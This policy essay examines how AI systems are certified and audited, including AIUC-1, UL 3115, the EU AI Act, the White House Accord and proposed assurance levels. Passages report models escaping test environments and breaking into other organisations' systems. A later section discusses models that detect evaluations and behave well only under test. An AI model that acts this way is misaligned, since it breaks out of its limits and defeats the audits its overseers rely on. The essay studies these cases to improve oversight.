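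Quarterly testing of the product itself is an advance on SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001. But the certificate can mislead a buyer in several ways, as Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The standard does not define an AI agent, so a vendor can choose which agent, tools and data to include, much as Microsoft could choose the requirements for Windows 2000. Some controls on safety and society involve judgment, and a vendor may be able to satisfy them with documents alone. The certificate also reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results. Schellman's account of the process does not mention any test result that would cause a vendor to lose its certificate.

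The larger problem is that AIUC does so many jobs. It writes the standard, helps vendors prepare, tests their agents, issues the certificates, approves the auditors and sells insurance to certified vendors. The vendor chooses the auditor. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 crisis, debt issuers paid those agencies for ratings that turned out to be inflated.

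AIUC's founders argue that the insurance keeps them honest, because they would lose money if a certified agent caused losses. The same argument worked for the fire insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories, but it depends on how much of the loss AIUC would pay. Suppose AIUC earns $100,000 a year from a vendor in fees and premiums, and a failure by the vendor's agent would lead to a $2 million claim. AIUC gains on average from certifying the agent if the chance of a claim is below 5% a year. If another insurer has agreed to cover 90% of the claim and AIUC still keeps the $100,000, that limit rises to 50%.

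AIUC faces no claim if a vendor buys the certificate without a policy. But the fire insurers had already insured the buildings where people installed labelled wires, so they would pay for a mistake regardless of what the manufacturer had bought.

In October 2026 the AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2, launched a joint offering with AIUC that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. It covers both the company, through SOC 2, and the agent, through AIUC-1. It does not by itself separate AIUC's roles, and it relies on SOC 2 just as the allegations against Delve have drawn attention to weak supervision of SOC 2 reports.

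### UL 3115: AI inside products

UL Solutions, which took over Underwriters Laboratories' testing business, certifies products that contain AI using criteria set out in UL 3115. Products that pass can carry the UL AI Mark. According to UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services*, the assessment covers the system's robustness, how its maker collects and handles data, how people can oversee it, and whether its behaviour is transparent and explainable. Assessors judge these against the product's intended use, so a companion robot and a factory sensor would face different expectations. UL 3115 works alongside existing safety standards, which still cover electric shock and fire.

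UL 3115 is an "outline of investigation", a document UL uses before there is a full consensus standard. This is a normal start, and the first hoverboard standard began the same way. UL Solutions sells training and advice on AI. It also sells a separate service that verifies marketing claims about data privacy, transparency and whether an algorithm's results can be reproduced. A shopper could easily confuse a verified claim with a safety certificate.

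The original UL label depended on repeated factory visits. Later checks matter even more for AI products, because a maker can change the AI through an online update after the product is sold. UL Solutions' description of the service doesn't include a retest interval or a rule for withdrawing the mark.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | UL 3115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the certifier examines | How an organisation manages AI | A particular AI agent and the controls around it | A product that contains AI |
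| Issuer | Certification bodies, which national accreditors approve | AIUC, after an audit by a firm it has approved | UL Solutions |
| Payer | The organisation | The agent's vendor | The product's maker |
| Repeat checks | Audits about once a year, renewal after three years | Tests every quarter, audit every year | No interval in UL Solutions' service description |
| Withdrawal | Suspension for a major failing or refusal to cooperate | No rule in Schellman's account | No rule in UL Solutions' service description |

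### How outsiders get to test frontier models

Frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, raise risks that these schemes were not mainly built for, such as help with biological weapons. Specialist evaluators and government institutes test for those risks. They tell the developer what they found and sometimes publish a report, but they don't issue a seal.

Testers usually need an agreement with the developer, which sets which version of the model they get and for how long. It may also cover whether they can switch off the model's safeguards, whether they can read its step-by-step reasoning, and what they may publish. METR, a non-profit that measures how well models can work on their own, does not take payment for such evaluations, though developers have given it free use of their models. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but METR still depends on developers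 for future access. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

Government institutes also relied on voluntary access at first. Leading developers agreed at a British summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models, but Politico reported the following April that most had not given Britain's institute access before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, and the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from both companies before the end of the year.

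A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government could see top models up to 30 days before release. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the government's other actions have turned this into licensing in practice. A tester with government power behind it is harder to refuse than METR. But institutes still don't publicly declare models safe, so customers can't treat their involvement as a certificate.

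### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to complete a "conformity assessment" before selling an AI system for certain high-risk uses. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, the provider carries out the assessment itself and then applies the CE mark. Hiring software that must have an outside audit in New York therefore doesn't need one in Europe, although the Act requires the provider to check far more than selection rates.

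Outside examiners, called notified bodies, assess two main groups of AI systems: biometric systems, such as facial recognition, if the provider has not fully followed official European standards, and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for the listed uses and five for products. The body must suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system no longer meets the rules and the provider doesn't fix the problem. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

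These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The official standards were late, and EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will not be enough to show compliance, because the EU has not adopted that standard as one that creates a presumption of compliance.

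Frontier models come under a different part of the Act, which does not provide for certification. Under a code of practice from July 2025, which Meta refused to sign, signatories must bring in independent evaluators for the riskiest models unless the model resembles one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

American federal law has no equivalent. A Senate bill, the VET AI Act, would have the federal standards agency write voluntary guidelines for outside assurance of AI, but Congress was at an impasse over AI legislation in September 2026, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. California requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks but does not require them to hire auditors. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting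 in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Another proposal would have governments license private bodies, often called independent verification organisations, to check AI developers. Hadfield and Clark set out the underlying idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as an acceptable rate of accidents, and private regulators compete to find the best way of achieving them. The government can withdraw a regulator's licence if it fails.

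The original 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given developers certified by a licensed body a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The bill did not pass that year. The defence would have been valuable to developers, so the scheme would not have depended on customers noticing a seal. But it would also have left injured people to bear more of the losses from a bad certificate. Fewer successful lawsuits would mean fewer insurance claims, which would weaken insurers' reason to insist on careful testing. Certifiers might also compete for developers by being lenient, and New York's experience suggests the state would find it hard to catch them.

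### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments or into other organisations' systems. According to Mascellino, the two-page accord has four layers:

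- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (roughly, whether they do what their developers intend) during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the fixes.

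The structure resembles the one big public companies use for their accounts, with internal auditors, an outside firm and an audit committee, but it has no oversight board to inspect the outside firm.

The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with officials on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

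| What each company promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A published plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A board committee meeting on compliance, if possible | 31 January 2027 |

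The last commitment is looser than the rest because a company need only "aim" to hold the meeting, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Companies must also hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may have to agree on a fee and scope without knowing what it will measure. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

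The accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, and companies face no penalty for missing a deadline or ignoring a finding.

### The auditors' complaint and the administration's case

Audit firms soon criticised the lack of minimum qualifications for assessors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of "vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity". She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent reviews of assessors' work. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) adds that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

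Both have a commercial interest. Schellman provides accredited AI assurance, as Desai's article discloses, and a rule limiting the work to accredited firms would shut out many of its competitors, perhaps including small research groups that know more about frontier models. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and traditional auditors each have skills the other lacks. Her criticism is still right, because Delve's customers and TRUSTe's visitors had no good way to tell a careful examination from a careless one, and an accord that leaves the choice entirely to the developer risks the same problem.

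Under her remedies, the developer would still choose and pay its auditor. She also warns that an evaluator that helped design a company's controls should face scrutiny when it assesses them. That warning applies to AIUC's certification scheme, because AIUC helps vendors fix their gaps before it tests their agents. Schellman, which audits for AIUC's certificate, stresses that it does no consulting itself.

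*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration prefers working with the companies to regulating them, an approach the vice president praised at the launch. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he had seen "tremendous self-policing" by developers. He argued that the models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

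The best argument for this approach is speed. The companies are due to have auditors within about three months of signing, while Illinois's audits start in 2028 and Europe's main duties in December 2027. Written rules can also go out of date quickly. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had already made a congressional AI task force's proposals obsolete. New York City's law also shows that a legal requirement alone may produce very few audits. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start, and its text allows the measures to become law later.

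Trump's point about complexity is weaker, because the accord relies on an outside auditor understanding the models. The evidence on self-policing is mixed. Developers disclosed several of the incidents themselves, but Duball notes that The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

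None of the commitments with a deadline requires a company to name its auditor or publish what the auditor finds. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor without customers finding out, or hire a demanding one and get no public credit for it.

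## Which past practices can be carried over to AI

In the White House Accord, developers promised to hire auditors but did not specify how closely the auditors should look. Brundage and colleagues had proposed an answer in January 2026, in the most detailed plan so far for applying older auditing practices to AI. Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, published the plan while launching a non-profit institute that calls for such audits (Fortune, 2026). Some of his co-authors worked for organisations that test or certify AI, including AIUC and UL Solutions, which could gain work if the plan succeeded.

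### Four levels of assurance

The plan has four AI Assurance Levels. Each describes how much an auditor saw and how much it had to take on trust.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000–600,000 |
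| 2 (moderate) | Months | More of the system's inner workings, internal safety documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company is not deceiving it | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | Several years | All models, training data and safety-related messages | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
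| 4 (very high) | Continuous | All of that, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks, but could not say whether staff follow the company's written procedures. Level 2 auditors would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. At level 3, somebody other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. A level 4 audit should detect a training run that a company deliberately hides, and Brundage and colleagues think it might one day help to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

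They recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They call levels 3 and 4 "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". They guessed that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but only if large investments began soon. The main obstacle is completeness, because an auditor can examine every model it is shown and still not know about one that the company kept back.

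Like the assurance levels of the Common Criteria, the AI audit levels described by Brundage and colleagues indicate how thoroughly the auditor looked, not how safe the product is. An auditor working at level 2 could conclude that a company's safeguards are terrible, but customers could easily mistake a high level for a good result. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state its scope, level and conclusions in a standard form, which would help the customers who read it.

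### Expiry, accreditation and an overseer

Under the plan, each finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse automatically when one of them changed. Auditors would review areas that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and software would monitor for changes between reviews.

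Web certificates expire, and browsers reject expired ones, but nothing would stop a customer from using an AI model whose audit had lapsed. An expiry date for AI audits would therefore need someone to enforce it, and Brundage and colleagues suggest starting with government purchasing, especially in health and defence.

They also propose an accreditation programme. Auditors would first qualify in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then add specialities such as biosecurity. A non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) would oversee them. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. One way to inspect an audit would be to have a second auditor repeat the work with the same access, much as engineers re-measured pollution in the Gujarat experiment.

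Others have proposed similar bodies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single organization to handle both accreditation and funding. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026) predicted that the industry and the administration might settle on something like FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers.

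The PCAOB, the American accounting oversight board, was nearly abolished in 2025, following a recommendation in the Project 2025 report, a conservative plan for government, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. An AI overseer could face similar political threats. Brundage and colleagues would protect it by letting several governments appoint and remove its board members. But an American government that has weakened its own accounting board seems unlikely to share control of an AI overseer with other governments.

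On payment, they list several alternatives to letting developers pay their own auditors, including payment by insurers, by business customers or from an industry levy. They do not choose one, but they want progress by the end of 2026. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose a specific system in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Companies would have to pay into a common fund on a sliding scale, and a separate administrator would pick and pay the evaluator. Evaluators could not sell advice to the companies they examined. This is close to the system that worked in Gujarat, except that the administrator would match evaluators to jobs by expertise instead of at random.

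The fund would need to be backed by law. The nearest voluntary equivalent is the trust that pays for Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on removing posts. Meta initially put in $130 million, and Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust.

### Insurers and private verifiers

Insurers helped keep Underwriters Laboratories (UL) careful, and they might do the same for AI. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that insurers have reason to investigate their customers and charge careless ones more. The paper cites cyber insurance, where companies with weak defences pay higher premiums or cannot get cover.

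Insurers may face many AI losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If the losses are unrelated, it will pay about ten claims a year and almost never more than 20. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and the 1% risk comes from a single flaw that would hit them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but many insurers could not survive the bad year.

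Tomei and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest catastrophe bonds, which pass extreme losses on to investors. Some insurers have instead begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their coverage. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for ordinary business uses of AI, and less well for the risks of developing frontier models. That seems right, so insurers are least likely to help with the risks that people worry about most.

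Competing private verifiers are another option. They could try different methods and grow faster than a government agency, and a state could drop the bad ones. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, will let organisations apply for state approval as verifiers, but no developer has to hire one. Connecticut's pilot will approve up to five verifiers, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by a federally licensed verifier.

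Developers could look for a lenient verifier, as Kalkar and colleagues say banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A licence sets a minimum standard, but a company can still choose the most lenient verifier that meets it. If an administrator assigned the verifiers, they would compete for its approval instead of the developers', so private verification probably works best combined with the common fund.

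### Direct government testing

A government tester does not need a developer's repeat business and can use secret weapons information that few private auditors will ever see. According to Brundage and colleagues, the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. AI developers could cover the cost of government testing by paying fees, as American drug companies have done since 1992 to fund the government's review of their medicines.

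Brundage and colleagues reply that governments struggle to hire experts and keep up with the technology, but their own figures weaken this argument. They report that Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, while METR and Apollo Research, two leading private evaluators, had at most 70 employees between them.

Political control is a better objection to government testing. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator controlled by the White House. Government testing can also turn into self-certification. The American aviation regulator delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Governments should probably still test whether AI can help people make weapons, because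 private auditors would lack the necessary secret information, but the case for governments doing the rest of the testing is weaker.

### Will audits mostly make developers look good?

Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluation could "appear formally independent" while developers still set its terms. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with "employee-like" access. By October, Reuters had reported a dispute over what such reviews would make public, according to the references in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

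Developers can also shape which harms count. A draft bill from Anthropic would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Most harm from AI today is far below that threshold. The privacy seal TRUSTe is an uncomfortable precedent, since it helped websites hold off regulation but did little to identify the trustworthy ones.

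Outsiders with some access find problems that outsiders with none would miss, as the government institutes did, so an imperfect audit can still make a model safer. Whether it also informs the public depends on who controls publication. If the developer can block a bad report, the public will see mostly good ones and should discount them. Kalkar and colleagues suggest letting evaluators publish a formal finding of insufficient evidence, which is a useful safeguard because a company could then no longer improve its result by withholding information.

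### Where the comparison breaks down

UL could set an exact pass mark for a cable, but nobody has agreed on one for an AI model that can write poems, code and medical advice. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing whole AI systems, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports little consensus on how outside assessors should work, what they should cover or how they should disclose results.

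The Common Criteria are the closest counterpart to AI assurance, because they let sellers choose their own requirements. Auditors can check a company's claims without a pass mark, as accountants do for SOC 2 reports. But the company can then make claims that are easy to meet, such as "we thought about safety before deploying this system", an example given by Brundage and colleagues.

Frequent updates are a more familiar problem, as the patches to Windows 2000 showed. If a developer made a major change every two months, auditing each change at level 1 would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year. A large developer could afford that, but an audit that takes a month would be out of date a month after it finished.

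*AI Certification* recommends basing certificates mainly on things that stay relevant, such as ethics training for developers, and adjusting the technical criteria as AI changes. Certificates would then last longer but, like ISO 9001 certificates, would provide little information about the product. Brundage and colleagues' mix of yearly reviews and automatic monitoring is more promising, though they admit there is no agreement on how big a change should trigger a new audit.

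AI can also harm people who never bought it, such as someone whose medical records an AI agent steals. The people harmed by factory pollution in Gujarat were not the factories' customers either, and accurate audits helped them mainly where the regulator was likely to act. AI customers may demand protection for themselves, but they have much less reason to pay to protect strangers, so someone with legal power has to act on the audits.

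Accounting, with its four big firms, comes closest to AI's shortage of auditors, but AI also has few clients. Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An auditor paid equally by the six companies in the accord, and by no one else, would get about 17% of its fees from each. A large accounting firm would have enough other work to stay under the limit, but a small specialist might not.

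Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier models. Many of them know the developers' staff socially and have similar ideas about risk, according to research that Kalkar and colleagues cite. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) criticizes the state's law for describing a profession that does not exist. The audits start in 2028, which leaves some time to train people. UL's history is mildly encouraging because it also began very small, but it took decades to grow.

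Unlike the products certified in the past, an AI model may notice that it is being tested. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs of this than in earlier models. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, it could pass an honest and competent audit.

Car regulators have faced products that behaved differently when tested, though the schemes for electrical goods, games and websites did not. In 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers had found the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Auditors could likewise study how a model behaves in ordinary use, as UL did when it tested sprinklers that had hung in buildings for years, but they would need access to customers' conversations or a way to check them that protects privacy.

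The comparison with Volkswagen is also limited because its engineers wrote the cheating software on purpose, so investigators could look for it and hold people responsible. An AI developer may not know whether its model behaves differently in tests. Level 2 auditors are supposed to investigate such behaviour with some access to the model's internals, and examining those internals might eventually help, but past certifiers offer the least help with this problem.

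### Has AI had a market collapse?

AI had not had a market collapse by December 2026, though share prices fell. On 5 November the Nasdaq closed about 12% below its October record. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. These worries were about AI companies as investments and do not suggest that customers were abandoning faulty products. Census Bureau figures reported in December showed that business use of AI was still rising gradually.

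Trust is harder to judge. In a poll cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 86% of Americans wanted mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if development slowed. The public is clearly worried, but the situation is different from that of hoverboards, which large retailers stopped selling.

Developers therefore have less need of a certifier than hoverboard makers had in 2016. Some business customers still hesitate to buy, and Tomei and colleagues say that AI suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities (promises to cover a customer's losses) to keep sales up. Such guarantees are one of Akerlof's remedies. They may reassure a customer as well as an audit would, and a rich developer can offer them without letting anybody inspect its models.

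Without a collapse, most of the demand for assurance will probably come from purchasing departments and politicians. Purchasing departments that asked for SOC 2 reports often accepted whatever they were sent. Politicians can make audits compulsory, but they can also lose interest, as Congress did with online privacy. The share price fall may not help much either. Developers short of money may spend less on audits, although their investors may ask harder questions.

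After dot-com shares began to fall, Congress did not reform auditing until the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Proof that a major AI developer had lied about safety could prompt similar reform of AI assurance. It could also hurt honest developers. After a Chinese company sold contaminated baby formula in 2008, many buyers distrusted Chinese milk in general for at least a decade, according to Brundage and colleagues.

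Aviation offers a better precedent because the industry acted without waiting for customers to leave. In 1926, leaders of the young American airline industry supported a federal law that made some certification compulsory, because they believed aircraft could not reach their commercial potential without it. The rules applied to everyone, so a careless airline could not save money by opting out.
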